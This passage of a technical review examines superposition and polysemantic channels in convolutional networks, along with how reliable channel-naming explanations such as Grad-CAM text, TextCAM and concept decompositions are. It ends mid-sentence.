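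*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) also found that the activation function affects the layers before it. Functions that treat all directions alike gave continuous representations with no preferred axes, while those that single out certain directions gave separate clusters, often along the axes but sometimes at other angles. No activation function came before the compressed layer, so cutting off values there couldn't have produced the clusters. Training must have arranged the earlier weights to suit a function applied later.

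These experiments measure where activations lie, which isn't quite the same as what they represent. Bird points out that alignment over a whole dataset suggests that units stand for concepts but doesn't establish it.

### How similar are the channels of two networks?

If every channel encoded one concept and training always found the same concepts, two networks trained from different random weights would have the same channels in a different order and at different scales. Godfrey and colleagues tested something close to this by joining the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. The combined network's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals at all but one layer when the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, and it almost matched the originals when the connection could mix channels freely.

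The two networks' channels therefore partly match, and the rest of the information is present in both but combined differently. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly reports that an arbitrary basis works less well than the network's own, yet separately trained networks don't converge on the same basis. The ReLU favors representing patterns along a network's axes, but it doesn't determine which pattern goes on which axis or limit each axis to one pattern.

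### More concepts than channels

Fong and Vedaldi give the simplest argument for mixing. They observe that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to make sense of a complex scene, and conclude that the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of channels.

The argument is incomplete, because a network doesn't have to represent every concept in a list that people wrote. It could represent only the most useful patterns in its channels. To explain mixing, we need a reason why having patterns share channels would work better than leaving some patterns out.

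### When sharing beats leaving out

Elhage and colleagues offer superposition as a reason for mixed channels. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A "feature" here is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

Their toy model compresses a list of $n$ feature values $x$ into $m$ numbers $h$, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover the list:

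$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for images, since most positions in a photograph contain neither a dog's head nor a curve. A feature's importance reflects how much it helps with the task. For example, a floppy-ear detector helps a lot in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

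When features are rare, a network can reduce its error by storing two of them in one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows this with two features that are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the dimension stores only the first feature and the second is always read as absent, the average squared error is $p$. If it stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, a ReLU can separate them unless both are present and cancel out. That happens with probability $p^2$ and makes both readings wrong, so the average error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

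The break-even point depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, leaving it out adds $0.1p$ to the expected loss and sharing adds $1.1p^2$, so sharing is better only when $p$ is below about 0.09. In a related toy model from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), very important features get their own dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between can share.

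### Three features in two dimensions

For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement in a plane is three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The product of any two is −1/2. This is their interference, meaning the amount by which one feature disturbs the reading of another. With no bias, the model recovers these values:

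| Features present | Stored as | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty image. The arrangement therefore works well only if several features seldom appear together. Neither dimension stands for a single feature, since the second dimension is positive for the second feature and negative for the third.

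### Clean and mixed units in one layer

The compressed layer in this model has no activation function of its own and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on it, which brings both pressures together. It had ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units, which correspond to five channels at one position. As features became rarer, more of the units were mixed:

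| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | None |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2, which share 3 features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, which share 5 features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, which share 6 features |
| 5% to 8% | None | 5, which share 8 features |
| 4% or less | None | 5, with a pair of units for each feature |

In the second row, the three most important features each have their own unit. The next three share two units, with one feature activating both and the other two each activating a different one. A single layer can therefore contain both clean and mixed units, as real networks seem to. In the last row, all ten features fit because each uses a pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs.

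These solutions are tidier than typical training would produce, because Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each level of sparsity and show the one with the lowest error. They also report that the hidden ReLU in this version doesn't help with the task, so the model avoids its effect where possible. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

In other experiments, the first model tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often appear together and opposite directions to features that never do. This suggests that features that rarely appear together are more likely to share a channel. The cat-and-car channel described by Olah and colleagues fits this pattern, since cat faces and car fronts rarely occupy the same patch of a photograph, though one example is weak support.

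### Sharing by accident

Channels can also become mixed when a layer has enough of them to give each concept its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) calls this incidental polysemanticity and traces it to the random initial weights. By chance, one unit may start as the best detector of both dogs and airplanes. Training strengthens whatever already works, so the unit may end up detecting both.

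*Incidental polysemanticity* describes a toy model with $n$ features and $m$ units, where $m$ is at least as large as $n$. A penalty on the size of the activations pushes each feature onto a single unit. The chance that two given features start out strongest on the same unit is $1/m$, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. In half of these collisions, the two features have opposite signs, so the output ReLU can separate them and nothing pushes them off the shared unit. That predicts about $n^2/4m$ mixed units. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 mixed units if the model has 256 units, and 4 if it has 4,096. Experiments across that range agreed with the formula.

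Giving a layer as many units as there are features would remove the need for superposition, but accidental sharing becomes rare only when the number of units approaches the square of the number of features. A layer with 1,000 features would therefore need about a million units to make accidental sharing rare.

This exact mechanism probably doesn't operate in the feature maps of an image classifier, because it stores one of the two features as a negative activation, and a channel has no negative activations after a ReLU. The toy model's inputs also never contain two features at once, so sharing doesn't hurt its performance. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that a network could instead use context to tell two features apart if they never occur in the same setting, though they hadn't tested this in a realistic network. Dogs and airplanes would suit this approach.

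### What researchers have shown in convolutional networks

The effect of the ReLU has the best support, from the comparison of ResNet-50 with and without it. Mixed channels are also well documented in image networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 study and cites a 2017 example of a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

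The cause of the mixing is much less certain. A channel can respond to two features because their directions overlap, or only because their directions, though perpendicular, are not aligned with the channel axes. In the second case there is no superposition, and rotating the axes to match those directions would separate the features completely. Shi and colleagues stress that a list of neuron labels isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Showing superposition in the strong sense requires evidence that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has channels.

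Researchers can easily check for superposition in a toy model because they choose its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that superposition can't be measured exactly in real models because nobody knows their true features. Olah and colleagues' case of car information spread over dog channels is suggestive evidence of it. So are the overlapping weights that Fong and Vedaldi learned for different concepts, although the weights for "dog" and "cat" would overlap anyway because the animals look alike. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro still call superposition a hypothesis in their recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

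In language models, the balance between single-feature and mixed neurons seems to change with depth. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), early layers tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to single high-level features. Image networks may not follow the same order, since Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector one layer before the mixed channels.

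### What a final linear layer can and cannot undo

Because the classifier is linear, it can give each feature any effect on a class score, even when features are mixed across channels. This holds as long as the last feature maps contain no more features than channels and no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others'. The pressure for each channel in the last layer to encode a single feature must therefore come from the ReLU before the classifier or from tendencies of the training process.

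With more features than channels, a linear layer can't set each feature's effect on a class score independently. The three directions in the example above add up to zero, so their effects on any class score must too. Suppose the features are a dog's face, a wheel and grass. If the face adds 1 to the "dog" score, the wheel and the grass must together subtract 1. Each might subtract 0.5, in which case a wheel in the photograph would lower the "dog" score. With global average pooling, a Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU would then show negative evidence at the wheel, which would look strange but be correct.

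A further ReLU layer could have filtered out those two negative readings, but a CAM network has no such layer after its last feature maps. When two features share one dimension, the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU reading explains nearly all of it when the features are rare enough.

If small errors are acceptable, a linear layer can do much better. Shi and colleagues report bounds on the width needed for a single linear map to read every feature to within a fixed error. That width grows only logarithmically with the number of possible features, but nearly quadratically with the number present at once. Pooling makes this harder because a single position may contain two or three features, while the mean over all positions contains every feature in the photograph.

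So superposition helps the layer just before the classifier less than it helps earlier layers, whose outputs pass through more ReLUs. This layer also has less to store, since only differences that affect the class scores still matter. The networks that Zhou and colleagues built for CAM had 1,024 channels for 1,000 classes, enough for every class to have an independent direction. But the evidence for each class could just as well be spread over many channels, so each channel won't necessarily encode a nameable concept.

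Some evidence suggests that the last layer differs. When Godfrey and colleagues joined pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks, the loss in accuracy increased up to the third activation layer and then fell at the final one. Similarity between channels, measured directly, decreased with depth and then rose at the end. But by another of their measures, later layers were less alike between training runs, and a network with ten classes may not be typical.

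### Mixed channels or unnamed concepts?

Some channels that look mixed may respond to one thing that people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has recognised yet. To allow for such cases, they prefer to define a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, whether or not people understand it. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

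*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that a neuron in a language model may appear to respond to several concepts when the texts that activate it all contain the same word in different senses. Similarly, a channel in an image network may appear to mix concepts when the images that activate it share a shape or texture, as in the channel for vertical rails that Mu and Andreas found.

The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test on a channel that responds to both cats and cars:

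| Test | Superposition | Accidental sharing | One unnamed concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the layer to roughly the number of features | Cats and cars separate | They often stay together | They stay together |
| Retrain from new random weights | The pairing may return, because cats and cars seldom appear together | The pairing usually changes | The pairing returns |
| Retrain on pictures where cats and cars often appear together | They tend to separate | They may separate, since sharing now causes errors | They stay together |

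The earlier results on width don't settle the question because neither study counted mixed channels. Zhou and colleagues counted concept detectors, and Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people could predict units.

Lecomte and colleagues propose a test for accidental sharing that takes less work. The experimenter copies a mixed unit, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and continues training. If the sharing was an accident, one copy might specialise in cats and the other in cars. A split would also be strong evidence that the original unit didn't encode a single unnamed concept. It wouldn't completely rule out superposition, because the extra unit gives the layer slightly more capacity.

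The most direct way to test whether a channel encodes a single concept we have no name for is to find the property that its images share and vary only that. If cats and cars activate the channel because of a particular curve or sheen, a picture with that property and neither object should activate it, and removing the property should weaken the response to both. The pictures that Olah and colleagues generated already count against this explanation for the cat-and-car channel.

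## Can the weighted channels be read as a list of reasons?

A list of named, heavily weighted channels isn't a reliable account of why a network classified a photograph as it did. The weights reflect the class much more than the photograph, and the names usually fit only a channel's strongest responses. Methods that add up all the channels before choosing any words have done well in simple tests, but those tests check only the total and don't show that each channel means what its name suggests.

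Reading the weighted channels as a list of reasons depends more than any other use of CAM or Grad-CAM on the premise that channels encode separate visual concepts. Rewriting the layer in another basis can completely change a ranked list of channels, but it leaves the heatmap the same.

### Class-specific channels

Using a version of AlexNet with a pooling head, Zhou and colleagues ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by their weights for each class. They then displayed the image regions that most activated each top channel, and called these channels "class-specific units". The paper illustrates the top three channels for six selected classes, three from a network trained on objects and three from one trained on places. For "classroom", the top channels detected blackboards, chairs and tables.

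The "bag of words" comparison comes from text analysis, where it means representing a document by the words it contains, regardless of their order. A CAM network has this form because pooling discards position. But the comparison also requires each channel to have one meaning, as a word is assumed to, and the top channels for six selected classes are weak evidence for that.

The ranking can't explain an individual decision either. The class weights don't change after training, so every photograph gets the same list for "classroom", including "blackboard" for a room without one. To explain the score for one photograph, we need each channel's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its mean activation in that photograph.

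In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues named image regions instead of channels. They trained linear classifiers for ten kinds of scene on the pooled features of a GoogLeNet, using 4,675 photographs with full object labels. They then listed the six objects that most often overlapped with the bright parts of the heatmaps. This approach doesn't depend on the choice of channels, although the network wasn't necessarily responding to the object under a bright region.

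### Grad-CAM's written explanations

Selvaraju and colleagues turned the ranking into text in their longer Grad-CAM paper. They used a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of place, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Name the channels of the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, and discard any name whose IoU is below 0.05.
2. Compute each channel's pooled-gradient weight for the class of interest.
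3. Sort the channels by weight and take the five highest and the five lowest.
4. Present their names as the explanation.

For a photograph of a bookstore, the highest-weighted channels had names such as "book" and "shelf", and the lowest-weighted had names such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car". For a waterfall, the explanation included "water" and "stratified". In one failure, the network classified a picture with no rope as a rope bridge, and the explanation listed water and a bridge. Selvaraju and colleagues find these concepts indicative of the predicted class, but the same concepts would fit any other kind of bridge over water, so they don't explain why the network chose "rope bridge".

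In the elevator-door case, the heatmap correctly highlighted the door, but the text didn't mention it. The channels that detected doors fell below the IoU cut-off, so they had no names. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the cut-off to suppress noisy names, but it also removes real evidence from the text, even when a channel has a large weight. A reader who saw only the text couldn't tell that anything was missing.

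These are illustrations of what the method can produce. They don't show how often its explanations are right.

### Building classifiers for unseen classes

If channel weights reflect concepts, a description of a new class should indicate which channels matter for it. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) used this idea to recognise classes for which a network had no training photographs. They worked with 50 animal species described by 85 attributes, and 200 bird species described by 312 attributes such as throat colour.

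They first computed Grad-CAM's channel weights for photographs of the classes the network was already trained on. They then learned a linear map from a class's attributes to its channel weights. For a new class, they used the map to predict the channel weights from the attributes alone, then trained a new output unit until its actual channel weights matched the prediction.

The table compares this method with two others, ALE and Deep Embedding, which match class descriptions to a network's features more directly. The scores are harmonic means of the accuracy on known and new classes, so a method scores well only if it does well on both:

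| Network | Layers adapted to the known classes | Dataset | Channel weights | ALE | Deep Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Classifier only | Animals | 27.5 | 33.8 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-101 | Classifier only | Birds | 17.3 | 34.4 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-101 | All | Animals | 40.5 | 34.9 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-101 | All | Birds | 27.7 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| VGG-16 | Classifier only | Animals | 36.1 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
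| VGG-16 | Classifier only | Birds | 26.7 | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| VGG-16 | All | Animals | 48.1 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| VGG-16 | All | Birds | 37.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

The channel-weight method had the best score on both datasets, each time with the fully adapted VGG-16, but it beat both rivals in only three of the eight comparisons. The researchers tuned the rivals' settings on the test data, which gave the rivals an advantage.

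The results show that channel weights carry information about a class's attributes, but not that each channel encodes one attribute, because the linear map predicts all the weights at once. If someone rotated the channels, rotating the map in the same way would give equally good predictions. The only part of the method that depends on using the original channels rather than mixtures of them is a rule for when to stop training, which uses the ranking of the channels.

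The experiments also show that, even in a network without a pooling head, a ranked list of weights depends mostly on the class and little on the individual photograph. In a VGG-16 trained on the animals, the weights for two photographs of the same class had an average rank correlation of 0.817, compared with 0.076 for photographs of different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained the new output units on random ImageNet photographs, regardless of what they showed. For the birds, this gave the score of 37.0, and training on images of pure noise still gave 30.2.

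They also learned a map in the opposite direction, from channel weights to attributes, to explain predictions in text. The top attributes included 83.9% of those people had recorded for the birds. This tests whether the attributes are true of the bird, and an explanation could pass without identifying what the network used. Since the weights identify the class so well, the map could just have learned which attributes go with which class.

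### What a negative weight means

According to the Grad-CAM paper, a strongly negative weight means that the absence of a concept raises the class score. On this reading, the lack of sky, roads and cars helped the network recognise the bookstore.

Grad-CAM's formula doesn't support this. A channel adds its weight times its activation to the heatmap at each position. If a photograph contains no sky and the sky channel is inactive, the channel adds nothing to the heatmap, whatever its weight. In a network with a pooling head, it adds nothing to the score either. Suppose four channels in such a network have these values for a photograph of a bookstore:

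| Channel | Weight for "bookstore" | Mean activation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Shelf | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Person | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Sky | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sky has the most negative weight, but the people are the only evidence against "bookstore" in this photograph. The absence of sky matters only in comparison with an imagined photograph with sky. The same is true of every other absent thing with a negative weight, so a list of reasons that included absences could be almost endless.

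A negative weight can be misleading even when the channel is active. In the earlier cat network, wheels made no difference to the "cat" score, but a list of reasons would include the absence of wheels because the wheel channel has a weight of −1.

Adding the same amount to a channel's weight for every class can change the weight's sign, but it leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. So to tell whether sky would favour another class over "bookstore", we need the difference between the channel's weights for the two classes.

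### A correct weight with a partial name

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50 that activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Methods that use only the strongest activations label the channel as snow and miss its response to dog-like animals.

Suppose a channel labelled "snow" has a positive weight for "husky", and the photograph shows a husky on a sofa. The dog activates the channel moderately, which raises the husky score, so both the weight and the contribution are correct. But the explanation would list "snow". A reader might conclude that the network recognises huskies by their snowy backgrounds, a believable fault, even though the picture contains no snow.

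Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a channel's effect such names leave out. They set each channel of the ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and training loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. In the last group of layers, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 2.0% of its total effect on average, which is still about ten times as much as 100 average photographs would. The top tenth accounted for 39% and the top half for 85%.

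They also tested whether a channel's name predicts its activation. They used a model trained on images and text to estimate how likely each new photograph was to contain the named concept, then compared the estimates with the activations. For the ResNet-50, estimates based on names from Network Dissection, the source of Grad-CAM's written explanations, had an average correlation of 0.12 with the activations. For a ResNet-18 trained on places, the average was 0.20. Describing each channel as a weighted sum of several concepts raised these figures to 0.38 and 0.44.

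Replacing the ResNet-50's activations with ones predicted from Network Dissection's names worked barely better than using each channel's average activation for every photograph. On a scale where the average scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the names scored 0.017 and the weighted sums 0.073. Even the weighted sums therefore leave most of what a channel contributes unexplained.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, seem to reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave each channel's name to an image generator and checked whether the resulting pictures activated the channel more than ordinary photographs did. They tested 50 units from a ResNet-50's final pooling layer, each the average of one channel. Names from the method CLIP-Dissect passed 95% of the time, while names from another method, MILAN, passed 44% of the time, no better than chance. In a ResNet-18, names were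 generally less accurate in earlier layers.

The results are compatible because they concern opposite inferences. Kopf and colleagues show that the named concept usually activates the channel, whereas a reader of an explanation has to infer from an active channel that the concept is present. The second inference can be much less reliable. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports a unit labelled "building, dome" that responded to 90% of the pictures that matched its label, but also to 78% of the others.

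Even a much better label can mislead when its concept is uncommon. In the same study, a unit labelled "cross_walk" responded to 91% of matching pictures and 28% of the others. If one photograph in ten contained a crosswalk, only about 27% of the photographs that activated the unit would contain one.

Researchers are still improving channel names. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrasting examples lead to better labels for the channels of two ResNets, and *LINE* (2026) labels units without training a model to do so. Both first reduce each channel to one number per image, so their names describe the whole image. A channel named "ski" this way could be active on the snow, the sky or the skier's clothes, so the name wouldn't explain why a particular region of the heatmap is bright.

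### Concepts that drop out of the list

Suppose 20 channels in a network detect water, and each adds 0.05 to the "waterfall" score. Five other channels, one each for rocks, trees, moss, cliffs and mist, add 0.1 each. Water contributes 1.0 of the total of 1.5, but a list of the five largest contributions would leave out water. Ranking the channels by weight could leave it out too.

Real networks do spread evidence in this way, though usually less evenly. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important channels for a class, accuracy on that class fell sharply, and it kept falling as they removed more. The top five channels carry a large part of the evidence, but not all of it. Five channels were about 1% of the layer in the VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues explained.

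Grouping channels by name before ranking them would help if all the channels for a concept had the same name. But the 20 water channels might have names such as "river", "sea", "fountain" and "blue", and some might have no name, like the door channels in the elevator example.

### From weights to contributions

Ranking channels by contribution fixes some of the problems with inactive channels. Ahn, Kim and Kim took this approach in *WWW* (2024). They named each channel by using CLIP to compare the images that activated it most strongly with a large set of words. For each photograph, they ranked channels by the absolute value of activation times gradient and showed the names of the top ones with a heatmap.

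An inactive sky channel would therefore drop out of the bookstore list. But taking the absolute value hides whether a channel raised or lowered the score, so evidence against the class could appear in the list as a reason for it.

Ahn and colleagues tested their names only on output units, which stand for known classes by design. With about 80,000 nouns to choose from, their method included the exact class name for 64.5% of a ResNet-50's output units, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect. This shows that the method can recover a unit's meaning when it has one, but it does not show that hidden channels have single meanings.

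In the paper's main example, the network correctly identified a tench, a kind of fish, and the most important channel was also named "tench". The name may be accurate, but it hardly explains the decision, because it doesn't identify the features the network used to recognise the fish.

### How TextCAM turns channels into words

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) represents each channel's meaning as a direction in CLIP's shared space, adds up the directions, and chooses words for the total rather than for each channel.

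The direction for channel $j$ comes from comparing two groups of images from a reference set, the 100 with the highest activation on that channel, averaged over the image, and the 100 with the lowest. CLIP converts each image into a vector, and linear discriminant analysis finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups relative to the spread within each. If the high-activation images show stripes and the low-activation ones don't, $p_j$ should point roughly towards "striped".

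For a new photograph and a class $c$, TextCAM multiplies each direction by the channel's mean activation $a_j$ and its CAM or Grad-CAM weight $w^c_j$, then adds up all the channels:

$$T_c = \sum_j w^c_j\, a_j\, p_j$$

In a network with a pooling head and weights from CAM, $w^c_j a_j$ is channel $j$'s exact contribution to the score. An inactive channel therefore adds nothing, and 20 weak water channels can add up to a strong signal for "water".

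The last step finds a few words or phrases whose CLIP vectors add up to approximately $T_c$. The search penalises long lists and phrases with similar meanings, and the method displays the top five by default. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to build the vocabulary of colours, textures, shapes, objects and abstract concepts.

The method can also split the heatmap by phrase. It assigns every channel to one of the chosen phrases so that the average meaning of each group is as close as possible to its phrase, then adds up the weighted feature maps within each group. For a photograph of an egret, the groups for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different parts of the picture. Any grouping of the channels would produce maps that add up to the full map before any ReLU, so the fact that these do doesn't confirm the phrases. The method also has to put a channel with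 two meanings entirely into one group.

### What TextCAM's tests measured

The clearest test used computer-generated scenes of red and blue cubes and balls. Zhao and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same frozen network, one for shape and one for colour. For a red ball, the correct explanation was "ball" for the shape classifier and "red" for the colour classifier. TextCAM chose from six words and was right for all 100 test images with each classifier, even when the scene also contained yellow cylinders.

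In the illustrations, the two classifiers' heatmaps were nearly identical, so the words added information that the heatmaps lacked. But the test was easy, because each classifier had only two classes and the correct word was always the class name. The test shows that the total can distinguish colour from shape, but not that any single channel's direction is accurate.

In a second experiment, 90% of the cubes in a shape classifier's training images were blue, 90% of the balls were red and 90% of the cylinders were yellow, so the classifier learned to rely partly on colour. When Zhao and colleagues set 175 of the network's 2,048 channels to zero, accuracy on images with balanced colours rose from 75.67% to 84.33%, and the words TextCAM produced shifted from colours to shapes.

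However, the 175 channels were chosen with a separate linear classifier for colour, so the improvement doesn't validate TextCAM's words. Accuracy also rose from 87.67% to 95.33% on images with the same colour bias as the training set, where relying on colour should have helped. Removing the channels may therefore have improved the classifier for reasons other than colour. Removing 175 random channels would be a useful comparison.

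The third test used networks trained on different kinds of picture. TextCAM's top word was mostly a shape for networks trained on sketches and quick drawings, and more often a colour for those trained on clip art. These are the features one would expect the networks to use, but the result may only reflect the pictures. TextCAM finds a channel's meaning by comparing pictures, and black-and-white drawings can't differ in colour.

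### Do naming errors average out?

Defenders of these methods can reply that each channel's name doesn't have to be accurate. If the names are partly wrong but their errors are unrelated, adding up hundreds of channels should cancel most of the errors and leave the correct meaning. Even a name that correlates only weakly with its channel's activation could then be useful.

This works for unrelated errors. If $n$ equally weighted errors each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

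$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

With 2,048 channels, this is about 2% of $\sigma$ if the errors are unrelated and about 22% if their correlation is only 0.05. Adding more channels would hardly reduce the latter.

A noise test in *Choose Your Neuron* supports the optimistic case. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to reconstruct a trained classifier from its channel weights after adding random noise. Accuracy fell only slightly even when the noise was ten times the average size of the weights, but the noise had a mean of zero by design. The perfect score on cubes and balls also fits the defenders' reply, although the task was very simple.

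Naming errors probably have common causes. TextCAM uses the same CLIP model for every channel and looks only at the images with the highest and lowest activations. For ImageNet, it takes the top 100 images from the validation set. Oikarinen and Weng found that this many images accounted for about 2% of a channel's effect in the same layers of a ResNet-50. If many channels respond most strongly to something striking and more weakly to something more ordinary, their directions will all miss the ordinary part, and adding the directions together won't restore it.

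In the cat network, the total can be correct even if channel 1 has no single correct name. In the photograph with a face and a wheel, channel 1 contributes 0.5 to the "cat" score and channel 2, the wheel channel, contributes −0.25. If half of channel 1's top images show faces and half show wheels, its direction is halfway between "face" and "wheel". The total is then 0.25 times "face" plus 0.25 times "wheel" minus 0.25 times "wheel". The wheel terms cancel and leave only "face", which is the correct explanation.

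But if wheels activate channel 1 slightly more than faces do, all of its top images may show wheels. Its direction is then "wheel", and the total is (0.5 − 0.25) times "wheel". TextCAM would give "wheel" as the reason for the score, even though the score comes entirely from the face.

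## Do other units serve better than raw channels?

Some other units are easier to name than raw channels, but in convolutional networks the improvement has so far come from methods that don't fully reproduce the activations. The most recent exact method, *DUNE*, splits each channel into parts that add up to it. On the only convolutional network it was tested on, a single concept predicted these parts hardly better than it predicted the original channels. Sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions, did much better on that network, but the best of them missed about 16% of the variation in the activations.

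Splitting separates the concepts within one channel, but it doesn't collect the pieces of a concept that are spread across channels. A direction can do both, because it combines all the channels in the layer.

### Dividing one heatmap among several units

Let $a_{ij}$ be the vector of activations at one position and $\alpha$ the vector of pooled-gradient weights. Most methods that look for directions rewrite the activations as

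$$a_{ij} = b + \sum_m f_{m,ij}\, d_m + e_{ij}$$

where $d_m$ is the direction of unit $m$, $f_{m,ij}$ is how active that unit is at the position, $b$ is a constant (often zero) and $e_{ij}$ is whatever the method failed to capture. Multiplying by the weights gives

$$\alpha^\top a_{ij} = \alpha^\top b + \sum_m (\alpha^\top d_m)\, f_{m,ij} + \alpha^\top e_{ij}$$

The left side is the ordinary Grad-CAM map before its final ReLU. On the right, each term of the sum is one unit's heatmap, and $\alpha^\top d_m$ is that unit's weight. With a pooling head, summing a unit's heatmap over all positions gives that unit's share of the class score.

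If $e_{ij}$ is zero everywhere, the rewriting is exact and, like any change of basis, changes only how the map is divided. Otherwise the last term is also a heatmap, and an explanation that omits it can be badly wrong.

Suppose the only available direction in the earlier cat network, with weights of 1 and −1, is channel 1 alone, named "round shape". Its heatmap has a value of 1 at both the face and the wheel. The leftover heatmap has −1 at the wheel, which cancels the wheel's false evidence. Someone who saw only the "round shape" heatmap would wrongly conclude that the wheel counted towards "cat".

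### Directions for concepts that people have labelled

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, divided up the class weights instead of the activations. To get a direction for each concept, they first trained one linear classifier for each of 660 objects and parts, using about 30,000 labelled pictures from Broden. Each classifier detected whether its concept was present at a position, and its weights, centred and scaled to length 1, gave the concept's direction $q_m$.

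They then write the weights for a class as

$$w^c = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

with every coefficient $s_m$ positive and a residual $r$ for the remainder. The search adds one concept at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest residual. Multiplying both sides by the activations turns each term into a heatmap, $s_m q_m^\top a_{ij}$, and these heatmaps and the residual's add up to the class activation map. The same procedure works for Grad-CAM. There the weights can differ from one photograph to the next, so each photograph may need its own set of concepts.

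For one picture that the network classified as a topiary garden, the method divided the class score like this:

| Component | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 21.0% |
| Palm | 7.6% |
| Tail | 6.6% |
| Brush | 5.7% |
| Sculpture | 5.2% |
| Sheep | 4.5% |
| Flower | 3.4% |
| Residual | 46.0% |

"Tail" and "sheep" could reflect hedges cut into animal shapes, or directions that respond to more than their names suggest. The named concepts leave almost half of the score unexplained, and this picture was better than average. For a ResNet-50 trained on places, the mean residual was 65.9%. A large residual is expected in that network because 660 directions can span less than a third of the 2,048 dimensions in its last layer. Zhou and colleagues add that even a very large dictionary might not remove the residual, since the network may rely on visual features that match no human concept.

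The shares also depend on which concepts are in the dictionary. Directions for similar concepts overlap, as Fong and Vedaldi found for dogs and cats. If either "dog" or "cat" could account for the same evidence, the search selects whichever fits slightly better, and the other may receive no share.

Zhou and colleagues showed online workers two explanations of the same decision and asked which was more reasonable. On average, the workers preferred the concept heatmaps to CAM, Grad-CAM and a list of single channels named by Network Dissection. This preference is weak evidence that the heatmaps are accurate, because workers in Draelos and Carin's study preferred the less faithful of two heatmaps. In a second test, workers compared a ResNet-50 with another network that had made the same prediction. The concept heatmaps were only about as good as Grad-CAM, or marginally better, at helping them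 recognise the ResNet-50 as more trustworthy than weaker networks.

### Directions without labels

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find directions without a list of concepts. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, including its mistakes, and cut them into random crops. Each crop goes through the network and yields one average activation per channel. With one row per crop and one column per channel, these averages form a matrix $A$, which the method approximates by solving

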